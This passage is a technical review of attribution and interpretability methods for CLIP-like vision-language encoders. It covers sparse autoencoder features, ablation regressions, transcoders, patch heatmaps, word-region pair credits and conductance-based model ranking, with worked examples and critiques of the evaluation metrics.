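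Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, report that the units of autoencoders trained on models such as CLIP come much closer to having a single meaning than the models' own neurons. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, report more mixed results. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features and k = 64 on the class token after CLIP's last block, using ImageNet images. In the L-14 model, 17,455 features were active often enough to study.

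To label a feature, Dreyer and colleagues took the pictures that activated it most, averaged the pictures' embeddings from a separate CLIP model, and chose the closest class name from a larger version of ImageNet. The features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the principal directions of the same states. Part of this difference arises because a state with 1,024 entries has at most 1,024 principal directions to label.

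Most features were hard to interpret because their top pictures did not look much alike. Features that activated more strongly tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). The features that matter most to a score are therefore easier to interpret than a random sample would suggest. Some features stood for things that no ImageNet label covers, such as clip art, video-game graphics and maps of US states.

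### From features to the similarity score

Dreyer and colleagues apply attribution patching to these features, with zero as the replacement value. The attribution of feature j is

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂s/∂aⱼ

where s is the similarity score. Only the last layer normalisation, the matrix P and the cosine lie between the class token and the score, so it is possible to work out the derivative by hand. Let fⱼ be the vector that results from sending dⱼ alone through the normalisation and P. If the normalisation's constant β is small, then

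Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ kⱼ [cos(fⱼ, t) − s · cos(fⱼ, v)]

Here t is the text embedding, v is the image embedding, and kⱼ is a positive number that depends on the lengths of the vectors:

kⱼ = (‖dⱼ − mean of dⱼ‖ / ‖x − mean of x‖) · (‖fⱼ‖ / ‖v‖)

The first term in the square brackets is the logit lens. Researchers developed this technique for language models, where they apply the output layer directly to an intermediate vector to see which words it makes more likely. In CLIP, the technique compares a feature's direction with the caption's, as if no other feature were active. The result is the same for every picture, whether the feature is strongly active or absent.

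The full formula adds the feature's strength, aⱼkⱼ, and a correction for the other features, s · cos(fⱼ, v). A feature that points the same way as the rest of the embedding makes the embedding longer without turning it towards the caption, so it gets less credit. The three heads used earlier to show how removing a positive contribution can raise the score illustrate the difference. Treating each head's output as a feature and leaving out the layer normalisation gives:

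| Head | Logit lens | Strength × logit lens | Activation × gradient | Real drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.19 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Third | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.14 |

Only the gradient score gives the second head the correct sign. It still estimates the first head's effect at half its actual size and ranks the other two heads in the wrong order, because each removal is a large change.

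The gradient scores in the table sum to zero, apart from rounding. This always happens with a cosine, because doubling every term in the sum leaves the cosine unchanged. In CLIP, the scores of all the features, plus those of b and e, also sum to almost zero. These gradient scores show which features turn the picture's embedding towards the caption and which turn it away, but they do not divide a similarity score of 0.3 into parts.

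### Deleting and inserting features

Dreyer and colleagues tested the attributions on a CLIP L-14 model with 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the caption. They recorded the similarity score while setting the ten highest-ranked features to zero one by one. They also started with all features at zero and recorded the score while restoring features. In another deletion test, they ranked features by their average attribution over a class instead of separately for each picture.

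The features were ranked in six ways: by activation times gradient, activation times logit lens, the logit lens alone, activation alone, integrated gradients with ten steps, and at random. In the two deletion tests, where a smaller area is better, integrated gradients had areas of about 17 and 18, compared with between 25 and 26 for a random order. In the insertion test, where a larger area is better, it had 23, compared with 10 for a random order.

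Activation times gradient did about as well as integrated gradients with a tenth of the computation. Integrated gradients was generally better when more features were deleted, which makes sense because a single gradient is accurate only for small changes. Activation times logit lens matched both in deletion but often did worse in insertion. When few features are present, each one has a large influence on the embedding's direction, so the correction term that activation times logit lens omits matters more.

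Activation alone did not reliably predict a feature's effect on the score. In the L-14 and H-14 models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing or even lowered the score. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged attributions over random pictures instead of pictures of the class, every method that uses activations became much worse, and the logit lens alone did best.

These tests favour activation times gradient at the point in the network where an estimate is least needed. At most 64 features are active for a picture, and only a normalisation, a matrix multiplication and a cosine similarity follow the class token, so computing the exact effect of removing each feature would take a tiny fraction of the computation in a forward pass. The estimate would save much more computation in earlier layers, but there the change also passes through attention and MLP steps, which cause most of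 the error in language models. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) also argues that deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness.

### Features behind mistaken matches

The attributions are also useful for finding out why a picture matches the wrong caption. Dreyer and colleagues searched for such cases in a B-16 model:

1. For each ImageNet class, they computed every feature's attribution on about 200 pictures of that class and recorded its mean and standard deviation.
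2. They collected pictures from other classes that nevertheless scored high for the class name.
3. They flagged features whose attribution on those pictures was more than three standard deviations above the mean from step 1.
4. They inspected the flagged features by hand.

This turned up more than 220 failure cases of four types. To measure how serious they are, Dreyer and colleagues estimated the chance that a true picture of the class scores higher than one of the mistaken matches. They then repeated the measurement with a better caption that used the full ImageNet class name, including synonyms, and averaged several templates such as "an image of a …".

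| Type of failure | Cases found | Change in that chance with a better caption |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.15 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.06 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | +0.12 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.01 |

Many of the ambiguous-word cases are hardly errors by the model. A photograph of a construction crane matches the caption "crane", and the problem is using that word alone to mean the bird. The fuller class name accounts for nearly all of that row's improvement. With spurious cues, the caption is clear but the model still responds to something that merely tends to appear with the object, and better wording made no difference.

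Larger models separated true pictures from mistaken matches more reliably, although all four types of failure persisted. How much of the improvement comes from size is unclear, because the mistaken matches came from the B-16 model's errors, which puts that model at a disadvantage. The largest model, an H-14, also had different training data from the B-16 and L-14 models.

Dreyer and colleagues made the same comparison for linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. These classifiers use no captions, so they were less affected by ambiguous words and by text in pictures, but they relied more on spurious cues. The researchers found and corrected one such cue in a skin lesion classifier.

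### Fitting a regression to random ablations

Ablating components one at a time gives no direct information about what happens when several are missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, therefore ablate many at once. Their method, COAR, removes a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then fits a linear formula:

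output ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the components still present

The weight of a component is its attribution. The toy model with components A, B and C shows how this differs from removing one component at a time. Fitting the formula to all eight combinations of present and absent components gives these weights:

| Component | Drop when only this one is removed | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
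| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

Removing A and C together lowers the output by 10. Removing each one alone gives drops that sum to only 6, because C compensates for the loss of A when only A is removed. Their regression weights sum to 10, which matches the joint drop. But A's regression weight is 6, while removing A alone lowers the output by only 4. The two differ because a regression weight is a component's average effect across versions of the model with different parts missing.

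Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. For each image, the output was the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. They ablated new random sets of components and correlated the real outputs with the predicted ones. On a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the next-best method, which sums the effects of removing each filter separately. Conductance had a low correlation on all three classifiers.

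Conductance did better in Dhamdhere and colleagues' test, but that test measured something different, the effect of ablating single filters. COAR also has an advantage in its own test because it learned from random ablations of the same size as those it had to predict. On a smaller classifier, where COAR learned from ablations of 10% of the components, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test ablations covered 15%.

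COAR needs more runs than removing each component once would. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 ablated versions of the model for the ResNet-50, and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944 components (rows of its weight matrices). They report that COAR still beat the other methods with two to five times fewer ablated versions. Each ablated version can process every test picture, so the computation per picture falls as more pictures are explained.

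Shah and colleagues also caution that ablation does not truly remove a component. Setting its weights to zero pushes the later layers into states that never occur in normal use, and COAR predicts the output in those states. Anyone who plans to edit a model by deleting parts needs this prediction, and Shah and colleagues use it to edit CLIP.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Instead of predicting the effects of damage, researchers can build a more readable copy of part of the model and take the attributions from that. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP: it reads the MLP's input, activates a few features, and predicts the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can also contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of all later layers:

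predicted MLP output at layer j = Σ (over layers i ≤ j) Wᵢⱼ zᵢ

where zᵢ contains the active features at layer i and Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix. Each term in the sum is the contribution of layer i to layer j.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trains such transcoders on CLIP's B-32 and B-16 image encoders. The main test swaps the real MLP outputs for the predicted ones and measures zero-shot accuracy. These are the results for B-32 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, where the unaltered model scores 61.65%:

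| Layers replaced (numbered from 0) | Class token only | Patches only | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 |
| 4 to 11 | 61.76 | 57.02 | 57.32 |
| 7 to 11 | 61.86 | 61.69 | 62.08 |
| 11 | 61.31 | 61.65 | 61.31 |

Replacing the class token's MLP outputs with the transcoder's has almost no effect on accuracy, but this is limited evidence for the transcoder because those outputs matter little. Gandelsman and colleagues lost only 1 to 3 points on ImageNet when they replaced the MLPs' direct effects with averages, a far cruder substitute. The patches are a harder test because CLIP's neurons act mainly by writing to patches that later attention heads read. For patches, the transcoder works from layer 7 onwards, which includes the layers whose neurons matter most, but replacing the early layers as well lowers accuracy by 10 points.

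The last row does not test the patches, because the model does not use them after the final block. For the same reason, the close agreement that *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports for patches in layers 10 and 11 comes entirely from layer 10. Some changes in predictions also do not show up in accuracy. Replacing all the class token's MLP outputs changed 10% of predictions without lowering accuracy, and replacing all the patches' outputs changed 35%.

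The transcoder assigns the largest contributions between neighbouring layers, and the class token draws on a wider range of earlier layers than the patches do. It is uncertain whether these patterns describe CLIP or only the transcoder's copy of it. Ordinary transcoders, which predict each MLP's output from that layer's input alone, reach very similar accuracy while giving earlier layers no credit, so accuracy can't show which division of credit is right. Ablating an early layer's features in CLIP itself would test this directly, by showing whether the later MLP outputs change by the amounts the transcoder predicts.

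## Tracing the score back to image regions and words

People who use an image-text encoder often care less about its heads and neurons than about which part of the picture, or which word of the caption, produced the score. In CLIP, comparing each patch's final state with the text embedding gives misleading maps. Contrastive training compares only the class token with the caption, so nothing in the loss trains a patch's final state to match the words for what the patch shows. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) ranked the 576 patches of each picture in an L-14 model by their similarity to a text describing one object, and the patches on that object were mostly near the bottom.

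### What each patch writes into the class token

A better source is Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of the image embedding into one vector for each position, layer and head. Summing a patch's vectors and taking the dot product with the text embedding gives one number per patch, and these numbers form a map when laid out on the patch grid.

*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layers separate to find where the local information is clearest. For each block, it sums a patch's vectors over the heads to get what the patch adds to the class token there.

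They tested the resulting vectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. In one test, they averaged the vectors inside a box and chose the category whose text embedding was closest to that average. In the other, called the pointing game, they took the map for an object's name and counted a hit if the highest-scoring patch was inside the object's box. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

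| Vector used for each patch | B-16: category | B-16: pointing | L-14: category | L-14: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Contribution, fourth block from the end | 7.9 | 38.4 | 35.8 | 60.8 |
| Contribution, third from the end | 25.5 | 60.9 | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| Contribution, second from the end | 37.0 | 62.7 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
| Contribution, last block | 43.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 68.9 |

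The last block did best on every measure, which fits the earlier finding that the last few attention layers write most of the embedding.

Liu and colleagues also traced why the final patch states do so badly. In the last block of the B-16 model, the attention output at the patch positions identified 35.7% of the boxed objects, while the patches' previous states identified only 5.2%. Adding the two together lowered the figure to 15.1%. The MLP is not the main cause, because giving every patch the same average MLP output made little difference.

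As with any credit to a position in a late layer, a high-scoring patch may hold evidence that came from elsewhere in the picture.

### Maps from attention gradients

Two other methods use gradients. In a single attention head, the class token receives o = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is what the head reads from position i. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to o, the derivative of the score with respect to the attention weight αᵢ is g · vᵢ. This derivative measures how much the content of patch i would raise the score per unit of attention. Multiplying it by αᵢ gives an estimate of the patch's contribution.

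Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use the derivatives without the attention weights:

1. After each block, average the states of all positions and compare the result with the text embedding to get a provisional score.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every attention weight in the block.
3. Set negative values to zero, then average over the heads and over the positions that are doing the attending. This leaves one value per patch.
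4. Average the maps of all blocks and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

The supplement to *LeGrad* compares step 4 to an integral over the model's depth. But each block's gradient is computed from a different provisional score, so the maps don't add up to the similarity score as integrated gradients would. They also leave out how later blocks process an early block's output.

On OpenImages V7, a large set of photographs with labelled points, LeGrad's maps for a B-16 model scored 48.4 for overlap with the named objects, while maps from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition scored 9.4. On deletion tests, the two methods were about equal when the most important regions were removed first, and LeGrad was slightly better when the least important were removed first. LeGrad is much better at outlining objects, but only slightly better, if at all, at finding the regions the model's output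 depends on. The comparison cuts every map off at half its maximum value, which suits some methods better than others.

For SigLIP, Bousselham and colleagues apply the attention-pooling head to each block's patches and use the gradient with respect to that head's attention weights. Every method they tried on SigLIP highlighted the same background areas whatever the caption. They therefore made a map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and blanked out any location where that map exceeded 0.8. This makes the maps cleaner, but less accurate if SigLIP does use those locations. LeGrad's overlap score for SigLIP was 25.4, about half its score for CLIP.

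Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, introduced for CLIP, normally uses only the last layer of the image encoder. The value of patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

The channel weight w_c is the gradient of the score with respect to entry c of the class token's attention output, so the sum is again g · vᵢ. For the spatial weight λᵢ, Zhao and colleagues take the match between the class token's query and each patch's key, before the softmax, and rescale it so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. They don't use the attention weight, the natural choice, because they found that attention was concentrated on so few patches that the maps looked like plain attention maps. They also merge the layer's heads into one, because maps made with separate heads highlighted the surroundings as well as the named object.

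An example with one head and four patches shows how the methods differ. For LeGrad, it covers only one block and one attending position.

| Patch | Match g · v | Attention | Contribution | LeGrad | λ | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Third | −0.2 | 0.14 | −0.028 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

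The second patch supplied nearly all of the head's contribution, but both gradient methods rank the first patch higher because it would have supplied more if the head had attended to it.

In Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, deleting pixels in the order of importance Grad-ECLIP assigned them gave an area under the accuracy curve of 0.246, where lower is better, compared with 0.285 for the next-best method. Grad-ECLIP also tied for first on the insertion test. In the pointing game on ImageNet-S, which includes object outlines, it scored 89%, compared with 58% for the next-best method. Adding earlier layers of the image encoder made the maps less faithful on the deletion and insertion tests, but for the text encoder, combining the last eight layers worked best.

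Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without Grad-ECLIP's maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the part with maps second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is for a one-sided test, and the result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

### An attention-only version, and a case against both

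Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, begin by proving that Grad-ECLIP is an attention method in disguise. Since o = Σ αᵢvᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂αᵢ = Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c

The right-hand side is Grad-ECLIP's weighted sum of channels, so multiplying the attention gradient by λᵢ produces the same map with less computation. This version, called Attention-ECLIP, matched Grad-ECLIP in the paper's tests except for small numerical differences.

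They then reject both versions for two reasons. The first is that merging the heads breaks the model. Merging them in the last attention layer of the image encoder lowered zero-shot accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet-V2 pictures from 55.90% to 2.22%. They argue that the maps therefore explain the broken model rather than CLIP.

They also object that the spatial weights can rank patches in the wrong order. Grad-ECLIP's code scales queries and keys to unit length before comparing them. For a query (1, 0) and keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. After scaling, they are 0.8 and 0.71, so the first patch gets the larger weight.

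Cui and Fan also explain how a broken model can yield attractive maps. The gradient shows where more attention would raise the score, whether or not the model attends there. To show this, they adjusted the attention weights of the merged-head model step by step to raise its score. Maps of attention times gradient changed as the output improved, while λ, which does not depend on the adjusted weights, stayed the same.

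The objection about heads shows that Grad-ECLIP doesn't explain what CLIP's last layer does, but it is a weaker objection to using the maps to find important pixels. The deletion tests measure the original CLIP's accuracy, and Grad-ECLIP's pixel ranking predicted the drop in accuracy better than rival methods' rankings did. Two models can also depend on the same pixels, so it isn't absurd for them to share a map, contrary to what Cui and Fan suggest.

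One can avoid both faults by keeping the heads separate, using their real attention weights, and summing attention times gradient over the heads. This gives nearly the same quantity as TraceCLIP's last-block contributions, which produce usable maps. The excessive concentration that Zhao and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from merging the heads.

### Why credit belongs to pairs

All these maps treat the caption as fixed. But the score is the product of two embeddings, so a region can raise it only by matching something in the text. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a car, and the caption mentions both. The table shows the credit each region-word pair gets in two imaginary models.

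| Region | First model, "dog" | First model, "car" | Second model, "dog" | Second model, "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Car | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

In both models, the dog region and the word "dog" each get 0.4 in total, and the car region and the word "car" each get 0.2. A map of the picture and a list of word scores would therefore be identical for the two models. But the first model matches each object to its own name, while in the second, the car region gets all its credit from the word "dog". A new map for the caption "dog" alone would not show how the regions and words were paired in the original score, because it would explain a different score.

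### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. Write the score as f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), where g(a) is the embedding of picture a and h(b) that of caption b. Each input has a baseline: a black picture r for the image and a row of padding tokens q for the text. Because f is a dot product,

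f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, q) + f(r, q) = [g(a) − g(r)] · [h(b) − h(q)]

Each bracket is the change in one embedding as its input moves away from the baseline. As with integrated gradients, the chain rule divides that change among the entries of the input:

g(a) − g(r) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ) Jᵢ, where Jᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g(r + α(a − r))/∂aᵢ dα

Jᵢ is a vector because the embedding has many entries, and these vectors together form the integrated Jacobian. The text encoder has its own vectors Kⱼ. Multiplying out the two sums gives the credit for each pair:

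Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ)(bⱼ − qⱼ)(Jᵢ · Kⱼ)

Apart from numerical error, these credits add up exactly to the left-hand side of the first equation. Moeller and colleagues assume the three scores involving a baseline are close to zero, so the credits approximately add up to the similarity score itself. This assumption may not hold for CLIP, whose scores have no natural zero. Cui and Fan's two mismatched pairs scored 14 and 16, compared with 29 and 35 for the matching pairs.

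In practice, Moeller and colleagues compute the credits at the second-last hidden layer of each encoder rather than at the pixels and words. They use 50 integration steps and add up the entries at each position to get one number per patch and text token. They acknowledge that hidden states this late in the encoder no longer correspond strictly to one place in the input.

For the pointing game, they used about 3,500 COCO pictures in which a mentioned object appears exactly once. They took the credits between the object's name and every patch. They also measured energy, the share of the positive credit that falls inside the object's box. These are the percentages for OpenAI's B-16 model:

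| Method | Pointing game | Median energy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| InteractionLIME, a simple model fitted to altered inputs | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| Products of final patch and token embeddings | 21.4 | 18.1 |

In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) report 77.5% in the pointing game on ImageNet-S, higher than the poor result in the last row. They also multiply final patch and token embeddings, but they average over 25 slightly shifted copies of the picture. The two figures are hard to compare because ImageNet pictures usually show one large object, which is easier to hit than the objects in COCO. Khan and Lee call their result a new record, but their table leaves out Grad-ECLIP's 89%.

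The match between words and regions varies a lot with training data and object. A B-16 model trained on LAION scored 63.3%, and 83.2% after ordinary contrastive training on COCO captions. Before the COCO training, average energy was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. In about half of the worst cases, the object appeared in a scene whose parts usually occur together, such as a bathroom or a baseball field.

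In pictures with two different objects, the credit between an object and its own name was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the credit between an object and the other object's name was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can penalise mismatches as well as reward matches. To support this, they swapped one object in a caption for a plausible but wrong one. The credit between the changed word and the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases in a hand-checked COCO sample and in 74.1% in a larger set of automatically generated captions.

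### Credit from masking

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, find pair credits without gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and text tokens, records the similarity score each time, and fits the formula

score ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over everything still visible, and the second over every visible pair, including pairs of patches and pairs of words. COAR similarly predicts a model's output from random ablations, but it removes internal components and has no terms for pairs.

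The weights in the fit come from game theory, with patches and tokens as the players and the model's score as the value of a group. A player's Banzhaf value is the average change in score when it joins a random group, where every other player is present with probability one half. The weighted version replaces one half with a chosen probability p. A high p keeps most of the picture and caption visible, so fewer inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. The better-known Shapley value gives all group sizes equal weight, so nearly empty pictures count as much as half-full ones.

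Under Banzhaf weighting, each player is present or absent independently of the others. This also saves computation, because FIxLIP can mask pictures and captions separately and combine them freely, so 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions give a million scores from 2,000 encoder runs. The number of pairs is still a problem, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. For larger inputs, the researchers fit only the pairs among the most important tokens.

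To test whether a method can tell objects apart, Baniecki and colleagues joined ImageNet pictures into a grid and wrote a text naming one or more of the objects. Their version of the pointing game measures the share of all pair credit that has the right sign, which means positive between a word and its own object and negative elsewhere. Random credits score 0.25. The results are for CLIP B-32.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
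|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values of single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The decline in the first two rows is unavoidable because those methods give each patch a single value, so they can't assign it to one word rather than another. Comparing the pair methods is more informative, and among them Integrated Jacobians lead once the text names two objects.

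The methods rank differently on insertion and deletion tests. On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP was better than both Grad-ECLIP and Integrated Jacobians at finding which sets of patches and words keep the score high or bring it down. It also found parts whose removal raises the score. Baniecki and colleagues say Integrated Jacobians did worse because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the image or within the caption. But FIxLIP also has an advantage because it learns from masked inputs and the test also masks them. It did better with p = 0.7 when less than half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more was missing. Its accuracy fell as the number of patches grew.

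Pair credits can reveal a wrong match that would look sensible on a heat map. For one photograph of a doll hanging between parking meters, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues also used FIxLIP to compare CLIP with SigLIP 2, and a later section covers that comparison.

Existing single-caption maps can also be converted into credits for word-patch pairs. In their 2026 paper on the "metagame", Baniecki and colleagues recompute a map such as Grad-ECLIP's with different words masked, then credit each word with its average effect on each patch's value. Any faults in the original map carry over to these credits.

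### Comparing attributions with people

The pointing game scores a map by how well it agrees with the boxes people draw, so a high-scoring explanation is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. If CLIP recognises a tennis racket partly from the court, a correct map should highlight the court, and will lose points for it. Conversely, Grad-ECLIP reaches 89% even though the head-merging it relies on leaves CLIP almost unable to classify pictures. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that localisation does not measure faithfulness.

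In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026), Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó compared attributions with where people look. They used the 18 scenes from a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide. In that experiment, listeners who heard "The boy will eat …" tended to look at the cake before hearing "cake", because it was the only edible object in the scene. After "The boy will move …", they had no reason to prefer the cake.

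Shankar and colleagues computed Integrated Jacobians for each scene and sentence in four CLIP models. At each point in the sentence, they added up each object's credit from the words so far, set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They then subtracted the other objects' average share from the share of the target, such as the cake. Before the target's name appeared, this difference was 0.267 higher after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move" (p < 0.001). At the name, the gap was 0.033 and no longer significant. A baseline that used only the text encoder and the objects' names showed a weak, non-significant trend in the same direction.

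This suggests that CLIP links "eat" to the cake in the picture as well as to the word "cake", but it does not show that CLIP predicts the next word. Shankar and colleagues note that the result could come from a fixed association between eating and cake, and that the original experiment can't rule this out for people either.

The word "cake" can also influence the credit for "eat", even though CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right and the state at "eat" contains nothing about later words. Shankar and colleagues ran the method on the complete sentence, so the credit for "eat" depends on how the end marker combines it with everything else, including "cake". Running the method separately on each unfinished sentence would remove this influence.

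The agreement also depends partly on the researchers' choices. They discarded negative credits as unreliable and report that this worked best of the options they tried, although Moeller and colleagues treat negative credits as evidence that CLIP penalises mismatches. The researchers also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative credit as soon as the verb appeared. They suspect a fault in that model or in their software, but have not yet investigated it.

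## Layer conductance compared across 48 models

Choosing an image-text encoder for a new task normally means testing every candidate on labelled images from that task. Yang and colleagues, whose mean absolute conductance score for blocks appeared earlier, try to predict without labels which models will do best on a new dataset. They measure how conductance is distributed across the blocks of the image encoder for 48 models on 21 datasets, and base their predictions on these profiles.

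The models range in size from a ResNet-50 model with 102 million parameters to a vision transformer model with 2.5 billion, and their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 24% to 84%. Most use vision transformers as image encoders, and the rest use ResNets or ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional design. One multilingual model uses SigLIP's image encoder, but the collection does not include SigLIP or SigLIP 2.

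### From a picture to a ranking

The method has five steps:

1. Take the length of the image embedding, ‖v‖, as the output to explain. This requires no captions or labels.
2. Compute layer conductance for each block with Captum's default settings, and reduce it to one number per block by averaging the absolute values. A 12-block encoder therefore gets a profile of 12 numbers. Average the profiles over 25 pictures for each dataset on which the models' accuracy is already known (a source) and over one picture for the new dataset (the target), then normalise them.
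3. Give each block a weight that grows with its conductance on the target.
4. Measure how far each source's profile is from the target's.
5. Predict the model's rank on the target as a weighted average of its known ranks on the sources, with closer sources counting more. Repeat this for all 48 models and sort them by predicted rank.

For step 3, let aᵢ be the target's normalised conductance at block i. The weight is

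αᵢ = exp(η aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η aⱼ)

which is the distribution that maximises Σ αᵢaᵢ plus 1/η times its entropy. The first term concentrates weight on high-conductance blocks, and the entropy term spreads it out. Yang and colleagues use η = 2. For step 4, if bᵢ is the source's value at block i, the distance is

D(target → source) = Σᵢ αᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / |aᵢ|

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. They call this the directional conductance divergence. In step 5, a source's weight falls with D at a rate set by a second constant, γ = 5.

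Here is the calculation for an encoder with three blocks and two sources:

| Block | Target | Weight | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The distances D are 0.22 and 0.38. Source weights are proportional to exp(−5D), so the first source gets a weight of 0.69 and the second 0.31. If this model ranks 4th on the first source and 20th on the second, its predicted rank on the target is 0.69 × 4 + 0.31 × 20 ≈ 9.

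The first source differs from the target by 0.1 at both block 1 and block 2. Block 1 adds more to the distance even though block 2 has the larger weight, because D divides each difference by the target's value at that block. With η = 2, this division has more effect than the block weights wherever the target's value is below 0.5. If a 12-block profile is scaled to sum to one or to unit length, its average value is below 0.3. The distance would then be most sensitive to differences in the blocks with the least conductance, although the weights are meant to emphasize the blocks with the most.

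The distance is asymmetric by design, so going from the first source to the target gives 0.29 instead of 0.22. Yang and colleagues argue that extra blocks should not count against a source that engages every block the target needs, because it is still a good guide to the target. They prove that any distance with this property must be asymmetric, which follows almost immediately from their definition of the property.

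Their own distance has the property only approximately, since every block keeps some weight. They prove that the weight outside the top k of d blocks is at most

((d − k)/k) · exp(−ηΔ)

where Δ is the gap between the k-th highest value and the next. For the top 3 of 12 blocks and η = 2, this limit drops below 1 only when Δ is larger than 0.55. The weights sum to 1 anyway, so for smaller gaps the limit guarantees nothing.

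### How well the predictions work

Yang and colleagues treated each dataset in turn as the new one and compared the predicted ranking with the models' real zero-shot accuracy. One simple baseline ranks models by ImageNet accuracy, and another ranks them by average rank. The other two baselines, ModelGPT and SWAB, learn to rank models from their accuracy on other datasets and from text about the tasks.

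The main measure is NDCG@5, which is higher when a predicted top five puts the best models first. In the main results, Yang and colleagues compute it only on models that appear in both the predicted and the real top five, and set it to zero if there are fewer than two such models. They apply the same restriction to Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings. An appendix adds the standard NDCG@5, which scores the whole predicted top five, and Recall@1, the share of datasets on which the method's first choice is the best model.

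| Measure | ImageNet accuracy | Average rank | ModelGPT | SWAB | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@5, shared models only | 0.539 | 0.524 | 0.544 | 0.616 | 0.707 |
| Kendall's τ, shared models only | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.318 | 0.365 |
| NDCG@5, standard | – | – | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.833 |
| Recall@1 | – | – | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.476 |

The headline claim of a 14.7% improvement over SWAB comes from the first row. On the standard version of the same measure, the lead shrinks from 0.091 to 0.005. The lead also depends on the cut-off. With the restriction to shared models, the method leads the next best by 0.009 for the top three and 0.050 for the top seven.

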